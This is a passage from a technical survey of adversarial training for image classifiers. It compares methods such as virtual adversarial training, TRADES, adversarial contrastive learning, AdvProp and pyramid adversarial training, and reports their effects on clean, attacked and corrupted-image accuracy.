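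The same approximation shows why random noise is a poor substitute for the search. With ten classes, H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, however many pixels the image has. A random perturbation spreads its length over all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so on average it causes at most 9/3,072, or about 0.3%, of the divergence caused by the worst perturbation of the same length.

Random perturbations also helped, but less than virtual adversarial training did. Miyato and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 4,000 labels and treated the other training images as unlabelled. Its test error was 14.87% with virtual adversarial training and 18.56% with random perturbations. On MNIST with 100 labels, the errors were 1.36% and 6.81%. With all the MNIST labels, virtual adversarial training had an error of 0.64%, slightly lower than the 0.71% of adversarial training with the true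 label and the same norm. All these errors are on unaltered images, because the method was meant to improve ordinary accuracy rather than resistance to attack.

A demonstration with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane suggests how it does so. At first, the boundary between the two classes ran through clusters of points. The divergence was high near the boundary, so training pushed the boundary into the gaps between clusters, and the points in each cluster got the same label. Zhang, Xing and colleagues similarly describe the second term of TRADES as pushing the boundary away from the data.

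A network could, however, satisfy consistency trivially by giving every image the same probabilities, because its output would never change under attack and its divergence would be zero. Virtual adversarial training and TRADES avoid this because they also train on a loss over labelled images. A method that uses fewer labels, or none, needs some other way to make the network give different images different outputs.

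### Adversarial training on unlabelled images

If most of the error under attack comes from instability, unlabelled images should reduce it almost as well as labelled ones. Uesato and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images, with a perturbation radius of 8/255. They used two losses on the unlabelled images. One is the divergence loss used in virtual adversarial training, but with a PGD inner loop. The other applies PGD training with pseudo-labels, which are the predictions of a classifier first trained normally on the labelled images.

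With both losses, adversarial accuracy reached 54.1%, compared with 32.5% with the 4,000 labelled images alone and 55.5% when all 36,000 images had true labels. The unlabelled images thus gave about 94% of the gain that labelled ones would have given. On SVHN, with 1,000 labels, the corresponding accuracies were 84.4%, 66.0% and 86.2%, so the unlabelled images gave about 91% of the gain.

Even with half of the pseudo-labels wrong, adversarial accuracy fell by less than 10 points. Uesato and colleagues explain that an image with the wrong pseudo-label can still teach the classifier to keep its output stable. In ordinary training on pseudo-labels, by contrast, each extra point of error in the classifier that produced them lowered clean accuracy by about 0.78 points.

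Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) independently reached similar conclusions in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They used a normally trained classifier to pseudo-label 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images, and then trained a new network with a TRADES loss on these and the labelled CIFAR-10 images. The new network reached 62.5% adversarial accuracy and 89.7% clean accuracy, compared with 55.4% and 84.9% for the original TRADES model. Ordinary training on the same images and pseudo-labels gave 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% adversarial accuracy, so the extra images improved robustness only in combination with the inner loop.

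Their SVHN experiment measured the value of true labels more directly. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised adversarial accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, and adding the same images with their true labels raised it to 86.4%.

Both papers also study a simple mathematical model in which robust classification needs far more data than ordinary classification. Points labelled +1 scatter around a centre μ in a high-dimensional space, and points labelled −1 scatter around −μ. A few labelled points give a rough classifier. Multiplying each unlabelled point by its predicted label and averaging the results gives a better estimate of μ. Wrong predictions cancel some of the right ones, but if most are right, the average still points along μ, and the noise shrinks as the number of points grows. In this model, the extra data that robustness requires can all be unlabelled.

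Real unlabelled collections include images of unknown classes, which can reduce accuracy. When Uesato and colleagues selected 500,000 images instead of 200,000 from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, adversarial accuracy under their strongest attack fell from 53.4% to 49.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.9% to 78.3%. They attribute the drop to the larger share of out-of-distribution images. Carmon and colleagues still found noticeable gains when only half of the unlabelled images were relevant.

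These methods are semi-supervised rather than self-supervised, since the pseudo-labels come from a classifier trained on human labels. Carmon and colleagues found that the version closest to self-supervision, an adapted form of virtual adversarial training, improved little on training with labelled images alone, and that pseudo-labels gave 3 to 6 points more.

### Adversarial contrastive learning

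Contrastive learning is a form of self-supervision that keeps different images apart without class labels. It makes two random views of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains a network to recognize which views belong together. If z and z′ are the features of two views of one image, and z_k are those of other images in the batch, the loss is

C = −ln [ exp(s(z, z′)/τ) / ( exp(s(z, z′)/τ) + Σ_k exp(s(z, z_k)/τ) ) ]

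where s is cosine similarity and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar features. The loss is low when the views of one image are alike and differ from all the others. Constant features would do no better than guessing which image a view came from.

Kim and colleagues use PGD within this task. Their inner loop changes one view, within 8/255, to increase C. The weight update then moves the perturbed view closer to the unperturbed views of the same image and further from other images. To test the features, they freeze the network and train a single linear layer on top of it using labels.

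On CIFAR-10, ordinary contrastive learning gave a clean accuracy of 91.3% and an adversarial accuracy of 0.6%, so self-supervision alone gave almost no protection. Adding the inner loop changed these to 83.7% and 40.3%. Supervised PGD training of the same architecture reached 81.6% and 44.5%, and TRADES 77.0% and 48.0%. Against ℓ2 attacks of length 0.5, which were not used to train any of these networks, contrastive learning with the inner loop reached 63.8% and supervised PGD training 59.3%. The adversarial accuracies come from PGD attacks, so a stronger test such as AutoAttack might lower them.

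Labels therefore seem to matter less for learning robust features than one would expect from the design of ordinary PGD training, though they still improve robustness to the kind of attack used in training. The choice of loss for the label-free attack also matters. When Kim and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss in the inner loop with cosine similarity between the two views, adversarial accuracy dropped from 40.3% to 9.3%.

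In *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, Ho and Vasconcelos (2020) aimed to learn better features for ordinary classification. They treat each image in a batch as its own class and the features of its views as the weights of a classifier. Perturbing one view changes its similarity to every image in the batch, so the attack makes views of the same image harder to match and different images harder to separate. On CIFAR-100, adding these perturbations to SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, raised clean accuracy from 53.8% to 55.5%. On CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference (83.3% in both cases). They mostly used the one-step attack FGSM, which did slightly better than PGD in their comparison.

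A survey by Qi and Shah (2022), *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, treats better general features and robustness as equally important goals. Some of the methods it covers attack the stored features of other images rather than pixels. This makes those images harder to distinguish from the image in question, so that the network cannot solve the pretext task with superficial cues.

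### Recent label-free methods

Training time is a particular problem for these methods, since self-supervised training often needs many passes through the data and the inner loop slows each pass. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (Ghofrani, 2025) reduces the number of passes by using many crops of each image at once. Combining this with "free" adversarial training improved clean accuracy and adversarial robustness in less training time.

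Other recent work starts from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its features, or embedding, with the embeddings of phrases such as "This is a photo of a dog". TeCoA, a supervised method, attacks this classification and retrains the model using true labels. FARE uses neither text nor labels. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) explains that FARE's inner loop moves the image's embedding as far as possible from the original, and the weight update moves it back. A frozen copy of the original image encoder supplies the target, which rules out the trivial solution of giving every image the same embedding.

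*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) re-implements FARE, among other methods, using ImageNet photographs without their labels. FARE's target comes from the model, so this part of the training is self-supervised in the strict sense, but the original embeddings already contain what CLIP learned from text. Researchers also still use language and labels. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines TeCoA with FARE because TeCoA uses text features and FARE uses image features.

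The losses differ mainly in the target the classifier or encoder must match on the perturbed image. In the table, p̂ is the current output, held fixed, ŷ is a pseudo-label, t(x) and t′(x) are two views of x, and φ and φ₀ are the retrained and original encoders.

| Method | Loss in the inner loop | Target | Use of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | −ln p_y(x + δ) | true label | in the attack and the target |
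| Virtual adversarial training | KL(p̂(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) | current output, held fixed | in a separate loss |
| TRADES | KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) | current output | in a separate loss |
| PGD training on pseudo-labels | −ln p_ŷ(x + δ) | prediction of an earlier classifier | to train the earlier classifier |
| Adversarial contrastive learning | C(t(x) + δ, t′(x)) | another view of the same image | to train the final linear layer |
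| FARE | ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂ | embedding from the original encoder | none during retraining |

The TRADES entry follows the published code. Carmon and colleagues point out that the TRADES paper writes the two outputs in the opposite order.

### Rotation prediction combined with PGD

A network can also learn a separate self-supervised task alongside PGD training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, added a small output layer that predicts which of four rotations a program has applied to the image. The loss is

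−ln p_y(x + δ) + 0.5 × R(x + δ)

where R is the average cross-entropy of the rotation predictions over the four angles. The ten-step inner loop raised both the classification loss and the rotation loss.

The paper reports gains on attacked, corrupted and out-of-distribution images, but only the experiment on attacked images combined PGD with rotation prediction. The other gains came from adding rotation prediction to normal training.

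| Measure on CIFAR-10 | PGD in training | Without rotation prediction | With rotation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accuracy at 8/255 | yes | 44.8% | 50.4% |
| Clean accuracy of the same networks | yes | 84.2% | 83.5% |
| Corruption accuracy | no | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| Clean accuracy of the same networks | no | 94.7% | 95.5% |
| AUROC for OOD detection | no | 91.4% | 96.2% |

The gain in adversarial accuracy was the same under 20-step and 100-step attacks, and an attack that does not use gradients did not lower accuracy further. Rotation prediction improved TRADES by less, about 1.2 points. Results were similar when the inner loop attacked only the classification loss, so the benefit came from learning to predict rotations rather than from attacking those predictions.

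Hendrycks and colleagues averaged over 19 corruption types, the usual 15 and the four extra. Accuracy rose by 11.6 points on Gaussian noise and 11.4 on glass blur, and fell slightly on JPEG compression. Rotation prediction also helped when some training labels were wrong, reducing the average error on CIFAR-10 from 27.4% to 21.8%.

The 4.8-point gain in OOD detection cannot be attributed to better features alone, because the comparison changed the detector as well as the training. The baseline scored each image by its maximum softmax probability. The new detector combined the classifier's confidence with its rotation loss on the test image, on the assumption that a network is worse at predicting the rotation of unfamiliar objects. The printed formula adds the two quantities, but one needs a minus sign, since familiar images have high confidence and low rotation loss.

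The improvement also varied across test sets. Against SVHN's house numbers, AUROC rose from 91.9% to 98.9% and FPR95 fell from 25.7% to 2.7%. Against CIFAR-100, the nearest of the eight test sets, AUROC rose from 87.2% to 90.9%, but FPR95 fell only from 45.9% to 44.9%.

The paper's strongest results on similar-looking outliers come from a different task, in which a network is trained on only one class and must reject all the others. On the CIFAR-10 version of this task, a network that predicted rotations and shifts averaged an AUROC of 90.1%, compared with 87.3% for a supervised detector trained with outlier images. Combining the two approaches gave 95.6%. None of these detectors used PGD.

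### What each kind of training teaches

Rotation prediction requires features that change when the image turns. Adversarial training does almost the opposite, penalizing feature changes that alter the output when pixel values change slightly in the worst direction. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rotation prediction helps because it requires information about shape. For example, a network may be able to identify a zebra from its stripes alone, but it cannot tell from them whether the zebra is upside down.

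Rotation can also be used for random augmentation, where the training set includes rotated images with their original labels and the classifier learns to give the same answer at every angle. In a comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, this lowered corruption accuracy from 72.3% to 63.7%, whereas predicting the rotation raised it to 76.9%, so seeing rotated images doesn't explain the gain. Accuracy may have dropped with augmentation because the classifier had to ignore orientation, which is useful for recognizing objects that usually appear the right way up.

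Milder augmentations, such as small crops and mirror images, train a network to be stable under changes that people choose in advance because they leave the object recognizable, though they can be large and easy to see. The inner loop uses the current weights to find changes within the perturbation radius, so these changes shift as the classifier improves. Stability under one kind of change need not bring stability under the other. The ordinary contrastive network had learned to match views with different crops and colours, but it still lost nearly all its accuracy to changes of at most 8/255.

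## What adversarial training does to accuracy on clean images

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered images, and the loss grows with the perturbation radius. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained ImageNet classifiers from scratch at many radii, using three-step PGD and an otherwise fixed recipe. The table gives the clean accuracy of three residual networks (ResNets), which are ResNet-18, the larger ResNet-50, and a wide ResNet-50 with more channels per layer.

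| ℓ∞ radius | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 69.8% | 75.8% | 77.0% |
| 0.5/255 | 66.1% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| 1/255 | 63.5% | 72.1% | 74.7% |
| 2/255 | 59.6% | 69.1% | 72.4% |
| 4/255 | 52.5% | 63.9% | 68.4% |
| 8/255 | 42.1% | 54.5% | 60.8% |

ResNet-50 lost just under 4 points of clean accuracy at a radius of 1/255 and 21 points at 8/255. The smaller radius is close to those that Kireev and colleagues favoured for corruptions on CIFAR-10. Small networks lost more than large ones. At 8/255, ResNet-18 lost 28 points, compared with 16 for the wide ResNet-50. Other architectures followed the same pattern, with the compact ShuffleNet losing 21 points at an ℓ2 radius of 3 and the large DenseNet-161 losing 11.

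Adversarial training with a very small ℓ2 radius barely lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 scored 75.6% at a radius of 0.05 and 73.2% at 0.5, but only 62.8% at 3. A radius of 0.5 is a much tighter limit on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because a 224 × 224 ImageNet input has 150,528 values. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by a third of a brightness level on ImageNet, compared with 2.3 levels on CIFAR-10.

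### The cost at the standard radii

Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network is the top RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% adversarial accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the same network after training, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that operation lowered this to 73.10%. Mądry and colleagues' network is 6.5 points below the top entry on clean images and almost 30 points below under AutoAttack.

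An ordinarily trained network on the leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and an adversarial accuracy of zero. Using it as the baseline understates how much clean accuracy robust models lose, because it is a smaller network and the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10. Against this baseline, the loss is now only about one point. To address this, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 RobustBench models with several ordinary baselines. The table gives the average shortfall in clean accuracy against the best ordinary model and against an ordinary model of exactly the same architecture, where Bunzel found a published figure.

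| Test | Shortfall against the best ordinary model | Shortfall against the same architecture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 7.7 points (20 models) | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 12.0 points (98 models) | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 17.9 points (30 models) | 8.5 points (30 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 29.5 points (38 models) | 14.0 points (10 models) |

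The second column is a closer, though imperfect, estimate of the effect of adversarial training itself. The baselines come from published papers and model collections with their own training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used additional data. Giving the ordinary networks the same data would probably widen the gap.

### An argument that the conflict is unavoidable

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue that part of this drop in accuracy may come from the data rather than the training method. They construct a classification problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

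Suppose that the strong feature matches the label with probability p = 0.95, and that there are d = 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03. The sign of any one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, but their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. The most accurate classifier therefore relies mainly on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift the weak features' means from ηy to −ηy. Their average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same change hardly affects the strong feature, which is always close to +1 or −1.

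Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean error of at most δ has

adversarial accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p)

against such an attack, for any p of at least 0.5 and below 1. The reason is that attacked inputs of one class look exactly like rare clean inputs of the other. Take an input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features look like those of class −1. Among clean inputs, this happens when the label is −1 and the strong feature is wrong, which has probability 1 − p within that class. Under attack, it happens when the label is +1 and the strong feature is right, which has probability p within that class.

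When the strong feature is +1, the classifier cannot distinguish attacked inputs of class +1 from clean inputs of class −1. If it predicts +1 on a share q of these inputs, it adds pq to its accuracy on attacked inputs of class +1 and (1 − p)q to its error on clean inputs of class −1. Each point of clean error therefore adds p/(1 − p) points of adversarial accuracy. The ratio is lower, (1 − p)/p, for attacked inputs whose strong feature is wrong, so adversarial accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error.

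With p = 0.95, a classifier's adversarial accuracy can be at most 19 times its clean error. The limit is 19% for a classifier with 1% clean error and 76% for one with 4%. At 5% clean error the limit is 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the strong feature. More training data cannot raise these limits, because they hold even for a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

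It is unclear whether photographs resemble the problem Tsipras and colleagues constructed. Their problem assumes that the robust feature predicts the label imperfectly, but people recognize most photographs despite small pixel changes, which suggests that robust features could be enough for high accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks may rely on brittle features even when better ones exist, and that people score below networks on some benchmarks.

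They also looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers of MNIST digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels no weight. Ordinary training on only the more strongly related pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding the weaker pixels back raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as expected from their argument.

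### More data and larger networks

Clean accuracy may also be lower because robust classification needs more data and larger networks than researchers have usually used. The evidence for this is strong on CIFAR-10, where researchers can now train on tens of millions of images generated by diffusion models.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the share of such images directly. They used TRADES at 8/255 to train a vision transformer (ViT), a network that splits an image into patches and computes the relations between them. They measured adversarial accuracy against 40-step PGD.

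| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Clean and adversarial accuracy each rose by about 17 points. The network overfits easily on the 50,000 original images, so other architectures would probably gain less.

Longer training and a larger network also raised both clean and adversarial accuracy. After 2,000 epochs, the base network had 94.35% accuracy on clean images and 71.31% under AutoAttack. Tripling the number of epochs raised these to 94.92% and 72.52%. A larger network trained for 10,000 epochs reached 95.76% and 74.97%, both higher than the top RobustBench entry. On CIFAR-100, the larger network reached 82.45% and 44.07%, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the top RobustBench entry.

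Clean accuracy also depends on the TRADES weight. Lowering the weight from 6 to 2 raised the base network's clean accuracy from 93.07% to 95.21% without reducing its adversarial accuracy, which rose slightly from 70.69% to 71.22%.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far such scaling can go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images from seven generators of differing quality, and fitted the formula

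loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The loss is that of TRADES, so it covers both clean and perturbed images. The constant E remains however large N and D become, and both B and E depend on image quality. With good images, the best use of extra computation was to enlarge the network and the dataset at similar rates. With the worst images, it was better to spend most of it on the network.

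Their best network used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ operations. The formula predicts that adversarial accuracy would level off near 90%, roughly their estimate of human performance on such images. Reaching the human level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as that network used. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) also points to the inner loop's heavy computation as an obstacle to scaling.

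Several older RobustBench entries use the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, so comparing them separates the effect of data from that of architecture. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) contributed two of these networks. The one trained without extra data has 85.29% clean accuracy and 57.14% adversarial accuracy, and the one trained with it has 91.10% and 65.87%. Later networks used synthetic images instead. One reached 88.74% and 66.10% with 100 million images, and another reached 93.25% and 70.69% with 50 million images from a better generator.

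In an experiment by Tsipras and colleagues, more data made adversarial training look worse compared with ordinary training. With few MNIST images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, because the perturbations acted as data augmentation and reduced overfitting. As the training set grew, ordinary training overtook it. This is compatible with the results above, because more data can help ordinary training first and adversarial training later, as on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training has little left to gain from more data.

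Data and network size therefore account for much of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, but may not account for all of it. In Bunzel's comparison, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models still average 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many training images per class, the gap is 21.2 points. On ImageNet, the gap narrowed between 2019 and 2024. The average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% to 77.4%, while the best ordinary model improved from 87.5% to 91.0%.

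### AdvProp and separate batch statistics

Adversarial training can also raise clean accuracy when it is designed to improve ordinary classification rather than to resist attacks. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, AdvProp. Like Goodfellow and colleagues' training, it gives equal weight to the losses on the clean and perturbed versions of each image.

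Earlier attempts to mix clean and perturbed images in this way had usually lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalization, a layer that subtracts each feature's mean over the training batch and divides by its standard deviation. Clean and perturbed images have different feature statistics, so a mean and standard deviation computed over both don't match either. AdvProp keeps two sets of batch-normalization layers and shares all other weights. One set processes clean images, and the auxiliary set processes perturbed ones, including during the inner loop. AdvProp discards the auxiliary set after training.

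The mismatch was measured by running clean images through each set in turn. EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, scored 77.1% with the clean set and 73.7% with the auxiliary set. The much larger EfficientNet-B7 scored 85.2% and 83.3%. A larger network evidently learns features that suit both kinds of image better.

Keeping separate batch normalization statistics for clean and adversarial images matters most for clean accuracy in small networks. With radius 4/255, AdvProp, which keeps them separate, beat mixing the images with shared statistics by 0.9 points on EfficientNet-B0 but by only 0.1 on EfficientNet-B7, where mixing alone already beat ordinary training. Architecture matters too, because mixing lowered the clean accuracy of every ResNet tested. On ResNet-50, mixing lowered it by 3.2 points, whereas AdvProp raised it by 0.4.

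The best radius also depended on the network. EfficientNet-B0 did better at 1/255 (77.6%) than at 4/255 (77.1%), while EfficientNet-B7 gained slightly from the larger radius. AdvProp's benefit partly overlaps with that of other augmentation. Starting from basic preprocessing, AdvProp added 0.9 points to EfficientNet-B7, and AutoAugment, a learned set of image transformations, added 0.5, but the two together added only 1.2.

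Each AdvProp update with a five-step inner loop needs seven gradient computations, five for the attack and one each for the clean and adversarial batches. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) found that shortening training to 15 epochs to offset this extra computation severely reduced AdvProp's accuracy, to 66.8%. Part of the gain therefore depends on using much more compute for training.

### Pyramid adversarial training

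Vision transformers do not use batch normalization, so AdvProp does not apply to them directly. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues, in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, changed the perturbation instead. A large change to individual pixels can destroy the object, whereas an equally large change in brightness usually leaves it recognizable. Their inner loop therefore combines small changes to single pixels with larger changes to whole blocks:

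δ = δ₁ + 10 × δ₁₆ + 20 × δ₃₂

Within each colour channel, all values in a 16 × 16 block of δ₁₆ are the same, as are all values in a 32 × 32 block of δ₃₂. Each component is at most 6/255 before multiplication, so the attack can change a single pixel by up to 6 brightness levels, a small block by up to 60 and a large block by up to 120. This is far outside the radii used for defence.

The training loss again covers clean and perturbed images. To prevent label leaking, the inner loop pushes the output towards a random label instead of away from the true one. Herrmann and colleagues also use the same dropout pattern, a random choice of units to switch off, for both versions of an image. Otherwise the clean images would train only part of the network, while the perturbed images would train all of it.

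The table gives both methods' clean accuracy on ImageNet and mean corruption error (mCE, lower is better) on ImageNet-C.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 | ordinary | 84.5% | 59.4 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | clean and perturbed images, shared statistics | 85.1% | 56.0 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | AdvProp | 85.2% | 52.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | ordinary | 79.9% | 52.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | random pyramid perturbations | 80.1% | 52.5 |
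| ViT-B/16 | adversarial pixel perturbations | 80.4% | 47.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | pyramid adversarial training | 81.7% | 45.0 |

Random perturbations with the same pyramid structure had almost no effect, so the gain comes from searching for harmful perturbations. Allowing changes to whole blocks raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points over pixel perturbations alone. For EfficientNet-B7, separate statistics barely changed clean accuracy but lowered mean corruption error (mCE) by 3.1.

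*Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) reduces the computation needed by learning one perturbation for the whole dataset and updating it with gradients that training already computes. Training took 26.6 hours and raised clean accuracy by up to 2.0 points, compared with 36.5 hours and 0.6 points for a one-step version of the original method. The gain was only 0.3 to 0.4 points with a different set of augmentations, under which ordinary training already reached 79.8%.

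These results are consistent with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which limits clean accuracy for classifiers that are robust to a given attack. AdvProp and pyramid training do not aim for adversarial accuracy, and a network trained partly on clean images can keep using brittle features while also learning more robust ones.

### Fine-tuning pretrained networks

Many classifiers are now pretrained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned on a smaller one. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy and robustness conflict even in fine-tuning without adversarial training. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on 14 million images, with seven methods and tested it repeatedly during the process against 15-step PGD at 1/255.

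On Caltech-256, a set of photographs of 256 kinds of object, clean accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 updates. Adversarial accuracy peaked at about 25% near update 400, then fell to about 10%. This fits the idea that the network first adapts robust features and later picks up brittle ones that improve accuracy a little further. By contrast, accuracy on restyled images, such as sketches of the same objects, closely followed clean accuracy.

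On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the best compromise came from BitFit, which changes only the constants added within each layer. On Caltech-256 and a dataset of bird species, it came from Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules around the attention layers.

Li and colleagues also adapt Tsipras and colleagues' model to explain why updating more parameters should reduce robustness. This argument is weaker evidence than the experiments because it treats repeated uses of the same feature as independent. In their case of full fine-tuning, every weight on the weak features doubles, which cannot change any decision, yet their formula implies that the classifier can now work with weaker features.

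Adversarial pretraining can raise clean accuracy on a new task, even though it lowers accuracy on the original one. Salman and colleagues froze networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer on CIFAR-10. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 78.2%, and one pretrained adversarially at 8/255 reached 93.7%. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the gap shrank to 0.9 points, with the ordinary network at 97.1% and the adversarially pretrained one at 98.0%. Across 12 datasets, the best adversarially pretrained networks generally matched or beat ordinary ones.

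Among networks pretrained at the same radius, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on the new tasks. The best ℓ2 radius was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suspected that image detail explained the difference, since CIFAR images are tiny and must be enlarged for an ImageNet network. When they first shrank every dataset to 32 × 32 pixels, accuracy varied with the radius in much the same way on all of them.

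## What adversarial training does to accuracy on corrupted images

Adversarial training can raise or lower accuracy on corrupted images. Early studies found gains on CIFAR-10-C but losses of about 10 points on ImageNet-C. These studies tested published networks without adjusting the perturbation radius. When researchers later varied the radius, small values raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 8 to 9 points, but accuracy on larger photographs rose by about one point at best.

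### Gains on CIFAR-10-C and losses on ImageNet-C

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors under attack and errors in random noise have a common source, so reducing one kind should reduce the other. Ford and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks published by Mądry and colleagues, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. The adversarially trained network tolerated stronger Gaussian noise before it misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of an image. Kireev and colleagues note that it also did better on CIFAR-10-C overall, but worse on fog and contrast. Ford and colleagues could not study adversarial training on ImageNet because they found no openly available network that was robust to PGD.

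Croce and colleagues compared the published CIFAR-10 defences in their collection, 39 trained for ℓ∞ robustness and 17 for ℓ2. The robust networks, particularly those trained for ℓ2 robustness, tended to be clearly more accurate on CIFAR-10-C than an ordinary network. Corruption accuracy also rose with adversarial accuracy, but this is weak evidence that robustness itself caused the improvement, because the networks with higher adversarial accuracy often had higher clean accuracy too.

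*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) found that adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinarily trained ones on ImageNet-C. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 39.2% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 29.1% for one trained with "free" adversarial training. A larger ResNet-152 scored 45.0% with ordinary training and 35.0% with adversarial training and an added denoising layer. Both gaps remained when the noise corruptions were left out.

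The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was already less accurate on clean images, at 60.5%, about 15 points below the ordinary network. Corruption lowered its accuracy by 31 points, compared with 36 for the ordinary network, so it was still the less accurate of the two on corrupted images.

Fog and reduced contrast account for about half of the average loss in accuracy in both networks. Adversarial training lowered the ResNet-152's accuracy from 49.1% to 4.6% on fog and from 42.8% to 9.3% on reduced contrast, but raised it by 3 to 4 percentage points on snow and pixelation.

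A different kind of adversarial training, against universal perturbations, gave a small gain. These perturbations are single patterns that fool a network when added to almost any image. Rusak and colleagues found that an AlexNet trained this way had 22.2% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 21.1% for an ordinary AlexNet. The gain came entirely from the noise corruptions, and accuracy on the other corruptions fell slightly.

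Adversarial training also lowered average accuracy on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits, but on different corruptions. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network averaged 75.6%, compared with 86.9% for the same architecture with ordinary training. It did worse than the ordinary network on brightness changes (27% against 88%) and impulse noise (55% against 96%), but better on fog (63% against 50%). A network trained with an ℓ2 attack lost much less on average, scoring 87.0% against 89.8% for its ordinary counterpart.

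### The effect of the perturbation radius

Kireev and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a range of perturbation radii. Corruption accuracy was 74.6% with ordinary training, 82.7% at the best ℓ∞ radius, 1/255, and 73.8% at the standard 8/255. The best ℓ2 radius, 0.1, gave 83.4%. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 95.1% to 93.3% with the best ℓ∞ radius and to 93.6% with the best ℓ2 radius. A larger network, WideResNet-28-10, improved by similar amounts on corrupted images, from 75.6% to 84.8% with ℓ∞ training and 85.5% with ℓ2 training.

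On CIFAR-10, training at the standard ℓ2 radius of 0.5 still gave 79.4% accuracy on corrupted images, almost 5 points above ordinary training, but at a radius of 1 the benefit was gone (73.7%). Training at the standard ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 slightly reduced accuracy. The difference between the two standard radii fits Croce and colleagues' observation that ℓ2 training helped more.

In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) trained networks with PGD at ℓ∞ radii up to 12/255. Accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C was highest for networks trained at a radius of 2/255.

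| ℓ∞ radius | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 |
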